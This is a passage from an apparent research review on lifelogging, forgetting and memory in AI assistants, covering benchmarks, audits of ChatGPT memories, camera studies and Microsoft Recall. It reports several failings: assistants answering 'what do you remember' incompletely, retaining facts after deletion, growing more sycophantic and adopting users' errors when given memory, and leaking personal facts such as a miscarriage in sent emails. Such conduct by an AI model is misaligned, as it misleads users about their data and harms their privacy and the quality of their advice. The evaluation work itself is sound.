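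Mayer-Schönberger argued that people who hold old information about someone can use it against them. He also argued that forgetting lets people generalise, forgive and change their minds, whereas a detailed record pulls them back to what they once thought and did. In one of his examples, a woman called Jane searches her old emails for the name of a café where she can meet a friend. She finds an angry exchange with that friend that she had long forgotten, and her resentment returns.

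His solution was to have the computer ask for an expiry date whenever people saved something, then delete it on that date. People could keep their wedding photos by choosing a date far in the future, but they would have to think about how long the information was likely to matter.

Anita Allen, also a legal scholar, had raised a related worry in her 2008 article "Dredging Up the Past". She thought lifelogs could encourage people to brood on failures and injuries they would be better off leaving behind. They could also expose people to surveillance.

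The evidence only partly supports these worries. Echo's users reread accounts of bad days without apparent harm, so revisiting painful material isn't always damaging. Jane's case is different because she was looking for a café and, like Meyer, wasn't prepared for what she found.

People asked to set expiry dates would probably always choose distant ones, since they are reluctant to delete even photos they never look at. Anyone who did choose a near date would have to predict what they will want years later, a kind of guess that Whittaker says people are "not very good at". Some would regret their choice, like the people who deleted everything after a break-up, even though they weren't upset when they made it. In 2019, Vitale, Odom and McGrenere showed 16 people videos of tools that would help them discard personal data. Some welcomed automation, while others wanted to make every decision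 themselves, so no single default would suit everyone.

Another reply is that software can make a record less prominent without erasing it, as a box in the attic and Pandora's Box both do. Jane could still find the angry emails by looking for them, but a search for cafés would leave them out. This would prevent many unwanted reminders and cause few regrets. But it doesn't address Mayer-Schönberger's worry about power, because anyone with access to the archive could still read the emails.

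Records can also protect their owners. Someone who has left an abusive partner may need the messages to prove what happened, or to remind themselves why they left. If bad feelings fade faster than good ones (the fading affect bias), a person thinking of going back may remember the relationship as better than it was. A system that deleted the messages after a year would remove the best evidence against that impression.

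### Forgetting in an AI assistant

An AI assistant complicates both sides of this argument because it acts on what it has stored. Suppose Ruth's father dies in the winter after his seventieth birthday. In May her assistant, which has his birthday stored, offers to book the restaurant again. Deleting more would not necessarily have spared her this, because the assistant needs a record of the death to avoid mentioning the birthday. If Ruth had deleted every conversation about the funeral because she could not bear to see them, the assistant would still have had the birthday but nothing to show that he had died.

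Something similar happened to the journalist Gillian Brockell, whose son was stillborn in 2018. Advertisers had worked out that she was pregnant and kept showing her advertisements for baby products. When she marked these as no longer relevant, she began to see advertisements for new mothers, apparently because the software treated her response as a sign that the baby had been born safely.

Making a memory less prominent is also harder in an assistant than in a photo album. A hidden photo has no effect on its owner until they open it, but an assistant could stop mentioning Ruth's divorce, say, and still let it influence which holidays it recommends. To prevent this, the assistant would have to leave the divorce out of the input it uses to write replies, except where it needs the information to avoid hurting her. Users can't easily check whether an assistant has done so.

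Old descriptions of the user may do harm that is harder to notice. Someone might tell an assistant at 24 that they are hopeless with money. At 30 they run a household budget without trouble, but the assistant still simplifies its explanations and steers them away from anything complicated. OpenAI's newer system can revise a note about a trip once the date has passed, but people get better with money gradually, and few would think to tell the assistant. The user may never see the note, only advice that seems to assume they can't cope.

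Break-up research suggests that people care about outgrowing old descriptions of themselves. For *Behold the Once and Future Me*, Pinter and Brubaker interviewed 11 women about what remained online after a relationship ended. They describe these remnants as markers of an identity that a person may no longer want others to see. No experiment seems to have tested yet whether an assistant's outdated profile changes how users see themselves or only annoys them. Researchers could test this by giving some users an assistant with a deliberately outdated profile and others one with a current profile, then comparing the two groups' choices.

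Mayer-Schönberger proposed expiry dates for data such as photos and emails, but they may suit an assistant's notes better. People feel attached to their photos, but hardly anyone would miss the note "hopeless with money", and the original conversation could stay in the archive. The software could suggest a date for each note, such as a few weeks for a diet during a sister's visit or a year or two for a remark about confidence, but a note about a penicillin allergy should never expire.

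The assistant could ask whether a note still applies instead of letting it lapse. That would work well for notes about food, but asking about a divorce or a period of depression would itself be an unwanted reminder.

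## Tests of assistants that hold a memory of their user

Evidence from cameras, photo folders and reminders applies to AI assistants only by analogy, but since 2025 researchers have also tested assistants that hold a memory of their user. Because chat histories are private, most of these tests give a model the generated past of an invented user. The researchers then know the right answer to every question, but they can't tell how often a problem comes up in ordinary use.

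### Questions about a year of conversations

*Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeDialBench, a test of how well software answers questions about recordings from an always-on microphone. One part starts from a week of first-person video of six people. The recorded speech was too sparse and noisy to transcribe, so a language model wrote conversations to fit summaries of each ten-minute stretch. The other part covers a year in an invented person's life. The researchers gave this person a job, a family and friends, and planned eleven strands of events, such as career and health. A language model then expanded the year into months, weeks, days and finally conversations. People checked each stage for contradictions, such as the character being in two places at once.

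A language model also wrote the questions, and about 3,500 passed the checks. Some are about what happened at an event or a detail of it, some require combining several events, and others are about when something happened. The software has to answer each question at a particular point in the timeline, using only the conversations stored before then. In many older tests, the software stores everything before it answers any questions, so it can draw on events that come later in the timeline than the question.

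Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of storing the conversations. Simple retrieval cuts the transcript into pieces and finds the ones most related to the question. A-Mem also keeps the original text but adds tags, keywords and links. MemOS replaces each piece with a structured summary, and Mem0 keeps only short statements of fact. The table shows the results for the invented year, with the December 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus answering the questions. Guessing would score 25% on multiple choice.

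| System | What it keeps | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | Original text | 75.2% | 46.2% |
| A-Mem | Original text with tags and links | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| MemOS | Summaries | 70.5% | 39.9% |
| Mem0 | Short facts | 63.5% | 20.2% |

A-Mem did better on open-ended questions here, so the paper overstates the case when it concludes that simple retrieval consistently beats more elaborate systems. The evidence is stronger that the two systems that kept the original words beat the two that replaced them, and that the one that compressed most did worst. This also held for the week of video and for a second model, GPT-4o-mini. Ren and Lu's smart glasses had the same weakness when they relied on written descriptions.

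Mem0 also lost information it had stored earlier. The researchers collected questions that it answered correctly partway through the year but got wrong once it had stored the whole year. They then limited its search to notes from before each question and let it retrieve five times as many notes. It still answered only 35% of the questions correctly, probably because later updates had overwritten the information it needed for the others.

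All four systems became less accurate as the year went on and there was more to search. Simple retrieval declined fastest, so summaries might become as accurate over several years, though nobody has tested that. Both language models are now well behind the best, and a newer one would answer more of the questions, but no model can recover words that the storage system has discarded.

### Facts that change or conflict

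ChatGPT's June 2026 memory system was meant to handle facts that go out of date. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for factual recall, which rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 82.8%. OpenAI wrote and scored the tests itself. It asked questions that require a fact about the user, such as which camera they own, and gave credit when the answer used that fact correctly.

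At 82.8%, the system fails about one such question in six. The figure doesn't separate answers that left out a fact from answers that used a wrong one, though the two errors affect users differently. An assistant that forgets which camera a user owns will give generic advice, as it would without memory, but one that assumes the user still has a camera they sold last year may lead them to buy a flash that doesn't fit.

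An assistant might also notice when its user's own account conflicts with the record. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Graph-Empowered Large Language Model for Proactive Information Access*, tested this with stories that people wrote about an experience and later retold. Their software found 86% of the events missing from the second telling. It found only 1 of the 24 details that contradicted the first telling, while the best older system found 4. In one such contradiction, the writer first placed a visit in mid-July and later in "April or June".

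The software relied on models as old as GPT-3.5, so current assistants would probably catch more. But the stories suggest a problem that better models won't fix. Fewer than 1% of the events in the second tellings contradicted the first, but people left out more than half of the original events. The researchers labelled the omitted events as forgotten, though people leave things out for many reasons. An assistant that mentioned every omission would interrupt constantly and rarely correct a real mistake.

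### What ChatGPT has saved about real users

Two audits have examined the memories ChatGPT accumulated about real users who downloaded and donated their data. Both cover the list of saved memories used before the June 2026 redesign.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. Only 4% followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI had told users could happen. The count doesn't show how many users would have objected.

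About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, such as names. About 7% contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such details unless asked. More than half of the participants had at least one such memory. These percentages are rough because a language model did the labelling and agreed with human labellers only 74% of the time. The paper also reports that 52% of the memories contained psychological information, but nearly three quarters of those recorded a wish or preference, which could be as ordinary as wanting to eat better.

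Dash and colleagues had a model compare each memory with everything the user had said, to find out how much ChatGPT had inferred. The model classified 77% of the memories as repeating or paraphrasing the user, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved a memory that the user likes Nirvana. Some memories that seemed unsupported came from uploaded files that the model didn't have access to.

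In its more favourable headline figure, the paper describes 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users said, but it measures this only by matching words. A note that Ruth "prefers vegetarian food" would score well because she did say "vegetarian".

People who had any saved memories had about 32 on average, so a 9% rate would mean roughly three doubtful notes per person. Few of these would matter, and a user who read the list might delete them. But in Risko's experiments, students often missed a word that someone else had added to their list a minute earlier, so users could easily overlook a plausible note from last year.

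Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 7,051 memories from a larger group of 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also found that users had asked ChatGPT to save fewer than 5% of the memories. Because such different groups gave similar results, this is the best-supported finding about what ChatGPT saved.

The paper reports that 41% of memories disclose health information, but it sometimes counts a person's age, gender or occupation as health information, and such details made up 62% of these disclosures. The model that scored the memories for privacy risk rated 82% of them "no risk", which must include more than half of those it had classed as health disclosures. It rated 3.6% as high or extreme risk, about the same share as among the users' conversations. The paper's totals therefore give little support to its claim that memory disproportionately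 keeps high-risk material.

Still, 3.6% is 256 memories, and some combined a diagnosis with the person's age and location. Others recorded a passing symptom, such as a cough with an evening fever, as if it were a lasting condition.

### What users can see and delete

A list of saved memories is useful for checking an assistant only if it is complete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested whether such lists are complete in June and July 2026, using two invented users and 83 kinds of personal fact, from age to surgery dates. The researchers gave the facts unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess, and mentioned them in ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but left the assistant's memory in place.

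The researchers counted a fact as stored if it appeared in the list visible to users or if the assistant revealed it in reply to a question. The table shows how many of the 83 facts were found by any method, how many were in the visible list, and how many the assistant named when asked in general terms what it remembered.

| | Found by any method | In the visible list | Named in reply to a general question |
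|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 26 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 33 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 5 |

Asking an assistant what it remembers is therefore a poor way to find out. Claude named 5 facts when asked but had at least 26 in memory. The lists of memories that users can view were also incomplete, to very different degrees. Google has since added a memory summary to Gemini, and OpenAI was replacing ChatGPT's memory system during the same weeks, so these counts may not hold for the current versions.

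Copilot and Claude also stored more when pasted text contained words such as "remember", even if those words were addressed to someone else, as in a forwarded email. The number of facts Copilot stored rose from 33 to 54. Claude had stored no identifying details from ordinary conversation, but in this test it stored half of them, including email addresses and phone numbers.

Finally, Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each fact again. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 27% of its answers, compared with 35% when they had deleted only the chats. Copilot did so in 24%, the companion app Replika in 13%, Claude in 0.6%, and Gemini in none.

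The high figures are worrying but inconsistent. In the version with pasted text, where Copilot had stored far more, it revealed only 2% after deletion. With just two invented users, a few facts can change these rates a lot. Companies may also need more than 48 hours to finish deleting, so some of the facts may have disappeared later. The result justifies repeating the test with more accounts and a longer wait, but it doesn't yet prove that ChatGPT's delete button fails a quarter of the time.

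### Agreement with the user

An assistant with an accurate memory of its user can still give them worse advice if that memory makes it more likely to take their side. The best test of this with real users is in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking whatever they would normally ask an AI, and sent an average of 90 messages each.

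The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose cases in which forum members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a student's full chat history, or with a profile that software had written from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

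The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without any context, and the estimated change in percentage points with each kind.

| Model | No context | With the student's chats | With a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
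| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the five models, a short profile did much more harm than the conversations it came from. One reason may be that the prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student, and two other results support this. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. Filling the input with chats unrelated to the student also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

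These models became less critical when they were given a profile of the user, or simply a lot of text, and were not using what they knew about the person to work out how to flatter them. A company may be able to fix this drop in criticism without giving up memory, and GPT-5.1's results show that a model need not behave this way.

The study is also a limited guide to real products. The students never asked for or read this advice, and the conflicts were not their own. The researchers could not access the companies' own memory features through the interface they used to query the models, so they generated the profiles with a simple method from earlier work.

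In a second test, the students rated how closely the model's explanations of American policy matched their own political views. Giving the model their chats made no significant difference overall, but when it had correctly inferred a student's politics, the ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale. This kind of tailoring does depend on knowing the user, and it is harder to notice than flattery.

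### When the user was wrong

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested newer models and three commercial memory systems, this time with simulated users. A user expresses a mistaken belief to an assistant. Later, a model answers a question on the same topic, with either the whole conversation or the memory system's notes in its input. For questions the model had answered correctly with no history, the researchers counted how often it switched to the user's mistake.

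The problem was small on questions about science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time when it had the conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% when it had notes. On moral questions, it switched 5.7% of the time with the conversation and 18%, 34% or 41% with notes, depending on the memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the conversation and 40.2% with notes from Mem0. Most people agree on the answers to the moral questions, but a model might still have read a stored moral rule as an instruction about how this user wanted it to reason.

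The notes did worse than the conversation because they kept what the user had said but often dropped the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the assistant's objection made almost no difference. Zep, another system, preserved some of the disagreement, and its rate on moral questions fell from 25% to 16% when the assistant had objected. The user accepting the correction helped most, cutting Mem0's rate from 42% to 7%. However, real users who realise they were wrong may just close the chat, leaving the memory system with no retraction to record.

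This agrees with what Jain and colleagues found in real chats, and with LifeDialBench. In all three, a model did better with the original words than with a short note about them. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or by summarising the whole exchange, without making recall of facts worse.

The notes also had a benefit. When the simulated user was right and the model had been wrong, they led the model to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of the moral questions and 38% to 43% of the scientific ones. Memory made the models follow the user whether the user was right or wrong, so remembering corrections would improve an assistant's answers to a doctor but worsen its answers to a patient with a mistaken theory about his illness.

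Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *PersistBench*. They tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a stored belief might bias the answer to a neutral question, and the median failure rate was 97%. But they built the test by searching for cases that made models fail. Software generated combinations of memories and questions, kept those that several models got wrong, and varied them to find more. Human reviewers then checked that the cases were realistic. The result shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but it gives almost no indication of how often users encounter it.

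### Facts in the wrong place

A true and relevant memory can still do harm if the assistant mentions it to the wrong person. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell when a fact is appropriate to share. Each invented user had more than 100 facts, and models carried out tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. The same fact may be essential for one task and out of place in another. For example, a medical history belongs in a letter to a specialist but not in a loan application.

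*CIMemories* reports that the leading models of the time shared as many as 69% of facts where they should not have. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the dataset's memories make sense only in combination with others, and that the public version lacks labels for much of the data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Small risks add up when an assistant does many tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) ran the same test on a small model, Qwen3-4B, over a series of tasks. After 48 tasks, the model had disclosed about 26% of the facts inappropriately at least once. If the tasks were independent, a chance of about 0.6% per fact and task would produce that total, because 1 − 0.994⁴⁸ is roughly 0.25. A user who checked a few letters would probably see nothing wrong. The paper's training method kept the total below 5%, so the problem is at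 least partly fixable.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful could make it worse at distinguishing what to keep private. In one example, a model mentions a family inheritance dispute in a visa application.

Jarin and colleagues showed that a commercial assistant can reveal remembered personal facts to other people. They got Gemini to write and send emails for an invented user, and counted personal facts that appeared in the emails but not in the current conversation. Across repeated attempts, 59 of the 83 facts reached the recipient at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage, and the overall rate was 32%. The researchers worded some prompts to draw facts out, so the rate for ordinary emails is probably much lower. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants would not send the emails on their own.

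Personal facts can also make an answer worse even when nobody else sees it. In 200 further cases, Pulipaka and colleagues paired memories from one part of a person's life with a question about another. The median failure rate was 53%, and the worst cases involved memories of school or upbringing that affected answers about health. Someone who asks about chest pain might get an answer built around their old fear of exams. The researchers found these cases by the same kind of search, so the 53% does not measure how often assistants fail in everyday use either.

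### Persuasion and advertising

An assistant that knows its user might also be better at changing their mind. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit a reader's personality could be more persuasive than messages that weren't tailored. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those facts, its advantage was not significant.

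Larger experiments have found much smaller effects from personalisation. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts showed more than 8,500 people political messages written by GPT-4, and messages tailored to the reader's characteristics were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues reported on conversations between nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence, had far larger effects.

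The larger studies deserve more weight, partly because they compared tailored and untailored AI messages directly, whereas Salvi's main comparison was with human debaters. But all of these experiments gave the model only a short description of each person. An assistant with memory may know which arguments have changed a user's mind before, what they are worried about this week, and that they tend to give in late at night, and nobody has measured how much more persuasive that would make it.

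Advertising gives companies a reason to use such knowledge, and their policies differ. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would choose them using the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. It also said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see chats or memories, and that users could switch personalisation off. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would carry no advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to select advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, though not in every country, and it says it leaves out subjects such as health, religion and politics. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to select advertisements.

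The small effects in the political experiments offer little reassurance about advertising, because choosing an advertisement depends mostly on knowing what someone is about to buy, not on persuading them. An assistant that has just helped a user plan a trip to Singapore already has that information. OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't affect answers is also hard for users to check, because an assistant with different memories of two users would give them different answers anyway.

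### Comparing the benefits with the costs

The benefits of memory are easiest to see in tasks where the user would otherwise have to repeat something. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks what they need to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it names a particular trigger for the user's camera and housing, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both of their flashes. Companies choose examples that make their products look good, but this one is plausible, and memory does save the user effort in it.

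It is less clear whether users notice the difference in general conversation. Giving Sumida and colleagues' AI diary more than a summary of earlier sessions did not detectably increase user satisfaction. In the Resonance trial, however, suggestions worked better when they referred to people's own memories.

PersistBench is one of the few tests to measure both the help and the harm of memory in the same models. Besides its 400 difficult cases, it includes 100 in which the model needs a memory to answer well. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the difficult cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. Across all 18 models, the ability to avoid misplaced memories was only weakly related to the ability to use helpful ones, which suggests that companies can improve one without giving up much of the other.

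These results can't show whether memory leaves a typical user better off. The percentage of facts an assistant recalls can't be compared directly with the percentage of its answers that are sycophantic, and several of the tests deliberately looked for failures. To weigh the benefit against the harm, researchers would have to give some real users an assistant with memory and others one without, then compare how well the two groups' decisions turned out.

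Future tests would also need to run much longer than any so far. Jain's students chatted for two weeks, and Jarin's invented users existed for two months. Sumida's diary ran for four months, but that study did not measure the quality of advice. No test has followed real users for months to see whether doubtful notes pile up or get corrected, or whether an assistant becomes more agreeable as its profile of someone grows. Jain and colleagues expect longer use to produce more mirroring, but they had no data on it. A year-long study would be difficult to run because the company would probably replace the model, and perhaps the memory system too, before the study ended.

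## Privacy harms in field studies and recorded cases

In Jarin and colleagues' test, Gemini emailed details of a miscarriage to a stranger, but the user was invented, so no one was harmed. Harm to real people is harder to study. Researchers have followed people who wore cameras and interviewed some of those around them, and a few disputes over personal archives have left a public record. Surveys and online comments mostly show what people fear, which may not have happened.

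### What camera wearers withheld

Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras*, had 36 undergraduates at Indiana University wear a smartphone around their necks for a week. The phone took pictures every five minutes between 8am and 10pm. Students could pause it or delete everything from the last 15, 30 or 60 minutes. In the evening they reviewed the day's pictures, deleted any they didn't want to keep, and marked those they would not be comfortable sharing with friends, classmates or the public. The analysis covers three days and 14,744 pictures.

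Students were comfortable sharing 92% of the pictures with anyone, and withheld about 4% from everybody. When researchers asked why they had withheld particular pictures, students said in more than a third of cases that they saw no good reason to share them. The other most common reasons were an object in the picture (31%), the place (23%) and the people (18%). The object was often a computer screen. Students would share 87% of the pictures that showed a screen, compared with 95% of the rest, but having people in a picture made no difference overall. Hoyle's team published a second analysis of the same pictures in 2015 and again found that screens were a leading concern.

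These wearers often most wanted to hide the email or bank page they had open, which the camera recorded by accident. An assistant connected to someone's email reads that kind of material by design.

The sharing figures cover only the pictures that students let the camera take. Students paused it about twice a day, mostly in bathrooms and in places that banned recording, and some took it off or covered it. They made much less use of the options to delete pictures afterwards. Only seven ever deleted the last few minutes of pictures, and 16 deleted nothing in the evening reviews. One student accounted for 214 of the 476 pictures deleted in those reviews. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that people control a camera on the spot to avoid a tedious review later.

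An assistant's temporary chat works like the pause button on a lifelogging camera, but it is harder to use at the right time. A camera wearer who sees a bathroom door remembers to stop recording, while a conversation about dinner can turn into one about a marriage without any similar cue.

The study was small and brief, and more than half of the students studied computing. The university's lawyers also helped write rules about where students could wear the camera. Someone who had bought the camera would have worn it in more awkward places.

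### People in front of the camera

The students in Hoyle's study reported almost no trouble with bystanders. None described a conflict, 26 met with friendly interest, and 24 said nobody had asked them to stop recording. One professor let the class vote on the camera, and the class allowed it. But one student's roommate disliked the camera and avoided the student for the rest of the study. The researchers know of this minor harm only because the student mentioned it, since they did not interview any bystanders. Each camera also had a sticker identifying it as part of a university study.

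*Encountering SenseCam* (Nguyen, Marcu and colleagues, 2009) surveyed bystanders in two places in North America and two in Europe. Participants handed short surveys to people they had just dealt with, who mailed them back. Most people would accept the camera for particular purposes. They wanted to know about it, to agree to the recording, and to give permission before anyone shared the pictures, yet they were unlikely to ask anyone to delete a picture of them. The researchers had presented the camera mainly as an aid for people with poor memory or eyesight, which may have made bystanders more tolerant.

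*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) reports on 12 sessions in Seattle cafés, where one researcher sat wearing video glasses with a dummy camera attached while another interviewed 31 customers. Sixteen were indifferent to the idea of such glasses recording them, 12 disliked it and one was positive. Eleven had not noticed the glasses, although the researchers had looked for interviewees who seemed to have seen them.

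Seventeen of the 31 bystanders wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording, but some thought this impractical or felt unable to insist on it. Some had specific reasons for disliking the glasses. A foster parent worried that someone might identify the children in her care, and a social worker worried that violent former partners might use footage to find their victims. Most bystanders have no such worry, so their average discomfort is a poor measure of how recording affects the people it could harm most.

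These studies suggest that complaints are a poor measure of how bystanders feel. Many want to be asked for consent but don't object when they aren't, and some never notice the camera. Wearers don't fully share the bystanders' view. Among Hoyle's students, 61% agreed that a wearer needs bystanders' consent in private places, but only 40% agreed about public ones. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 525 people in China about camera glasses and interviewed 20 more in pairs, also found a gap between what bystanders expect and what wearers are willing to do.

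Bystanders have even fewer signs that they are being recorded when the record is an assistant's memory. A café customer can at least see a pair of glasses, but Ruth's sister has no way of noticing that Ruth has typed something about her into a phone.

### Public reactions to the Looki L1

In *Black Mirror?*, Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) studied how the public reacted to the launch of the Looki L1 camera. They collected 2,711 comments in English and 2,342 in Chinese, posted between August and December 2025 on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They used software to group the comments by topic and read a sample from each group.

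In both languages, people compared the device to the television series *Black Mirror* and the novel *1984*, asked whether it was legal to record strangers, and said privacy had been lost years ago anyway. Some also thought it would help people with dementia, or complained about the price and the battery.

English-language commenters more often imagined using the camera to prove what a partner or friend had said and later denied, and one called it "anti-gaslighting tech". They also worried about hackers and distrusted large technology companies. Chinese-language commenters wrote more about employers and the state. Some called the device a gift to capitalists who would use it to watch exhausted workers, and others predicted permanent records on every citizen or an upgraded social credit system. Many considered such surveillance inevitable.

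The comments show which fears and hopes come readily to mind, but not how people behaved. Someone who wrote "straight out of Black Mirror" may still buy the camera, and someone who joked about winning arguments may never play a recording to their partner. Many comments were replies to influencers' reviews, so the commenters may never have used a Looki or met anyone wearing one. Ma and colleagues don't report how common each theme was. The two sets of comments also came partly from different platforms, so the contrast between them may reflect who uses Xiaohongshu or Instagram as much as cultural differences.

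These commenters wanted to use the camera as a witness, to settle what someone else had said. Lifelog designers hardly considered this use. In Sellen and Whittaker's scheme, people consult a record to help themselves remember. An assistant's summary would be poor evidence of what someone said, since it may contain errors and leave out the other person's side.

### What users think an assistant remembers

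People can judge the risk of telling an assistant something only if they know how long it keeps what they say. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 young people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed it lasted for only one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data, where strangers might come across them. A third group described software that picks out important points and stores them separately, which is close to the truth. Several, including one who did AI research, said they didn't know how it worked.

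The first belief was correct until ChatGPT gained its memory in 2024, so these users may have been out of date. It is also the riskiest belief, because people who expect a conversation to vanish have less reason to withhold anything. The second is partly right, because companies may train models on the same chats, but that training is separate from memory.

Zaman and Hoque write that most users wrongly assume a sensitive remark stays within one chat, but they take this claim from earlier research. Zhang's 18 interviews are too few to estimate the percentage of users who assume this.

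Few of Zhang's participants relied on ChatGPT's controls. One had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. Another could delete memories but doubted they would disappear from the company's database. Jarin and colleagues' deletion test makes that doubt reasonable. Participants more often protected themselves by leaving out bank details or removing names before sending a message. Hoyle's students likewise preferred pausing the camera to sorting through pictures later.

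An assistant can infer facts that users don't tell it. One of Zhang's participants was sure that ChatGPT could tell their profession from their questions, and another compared such guesses to "running naked". Participants wanted to see and delete what the assistant had inferred.

The available controls are also poorly suited to the way people come to regret a disclosure. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gathered 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had told an AI something and later wanted it to forget. They sorted the disclosures into 15 categories. Some are familiar from privacy law, but others, such as experiences that left a person emotionally vulnerable, are not. They recruited only people who had such regrets, so the incidents don't show how common these regrets are.

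They point out that switching memory off loses the useful notes along with the unwanted ones, and that deleting notes one at a time requires the user to find them first. Users have to choose a temporary chat at the start, so it doesn't help someone who asks for dinner ideas and ends up describing a quarrel with her sister.

Their alternative, FENCE, lets users pick categories once, then keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory, though the assistant can still use the information in its reply. Fifteen people who tried it and compared it with deleting memories afterwards found FENCE easier to use and more trustworthy, and had a clearer idea of what the assistant would remember. These are impressions from a short trial, and don't show how often the software would miss a sensitive remark over a year. FENCE also excludes whole conversations, so unless Ruth made an exception, mentioning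 the quarrel would keep her dinner plans out of memory too.

People who worry about privacy may still want a memory aid. In a survey by Jawaid and colleagues, 46 of 50 people were at least slightly concerned about a system that stores conversations, and they wrote more about data security and unauthorised access than about wrong answers. Yet 32 of the 50 said yes or maybe to an assistant that would listen with everyone's consent. The fear of unauthorised access has some basis, since Xu and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated attacks on assistants' stored memories, including those in released products.

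### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows computers. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the owner could later search for anything they had seen. Like Rewind on Apple computers, it kept the pictures on the owner's machine, and Microsoft presented this as a central protection.

Security researchers who tried an early version of Microsoft's Recall found that anyone who got into the owner's account could easily read its archive of screenshots. *FOCAL* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists what such screenshots can expose, including emails, chats, draft documents and passwords. On 7 June 2024, Microsoft promised to leave Recall off unless the owner turned it on, to encrypt the archive, and to require owners to prove their identity before opening it. Six days later, it pulled Recall from the launch planned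 for 18 June.

Microsoft gave the redesigned version to volunteer testers in November 2024 and released it to Copilot+ PC owners in most countries in April 2025. Its filter is supposed to skip passwords, card numbers and identity numbers, but in December 2024 the technology site Tom's Hardware found that the test version still saved some card and Social Security numbers. The released version is optional, and owners can remove it. In January 2026 the news site Windows Central, citing unnamed sources, reported that Microsoft was reconsidering the feature's future.

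Recall's redesign did little to protect people who exchanged messages with its users. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows version by default. Without the block, a recipient's Recall archive could keep a message that the sender had set to disappear, even if the sender had never heard of Recall.

There seem to be no public reports of anyone stealing a Recall archive. Outsiders found the worst faults in the first version before ordinary customers had the feature, so critics probably prevented the harm they foresaw. That version also shows that keeping data on the owner's computer is not enough to protect privacy. Someone who lives with a violent partner may have more to fear from that partner getting into their laptop than from a distant company.

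### ChatGPT logs in court

A copyright case affected far more people. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's conversations for signs that it had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

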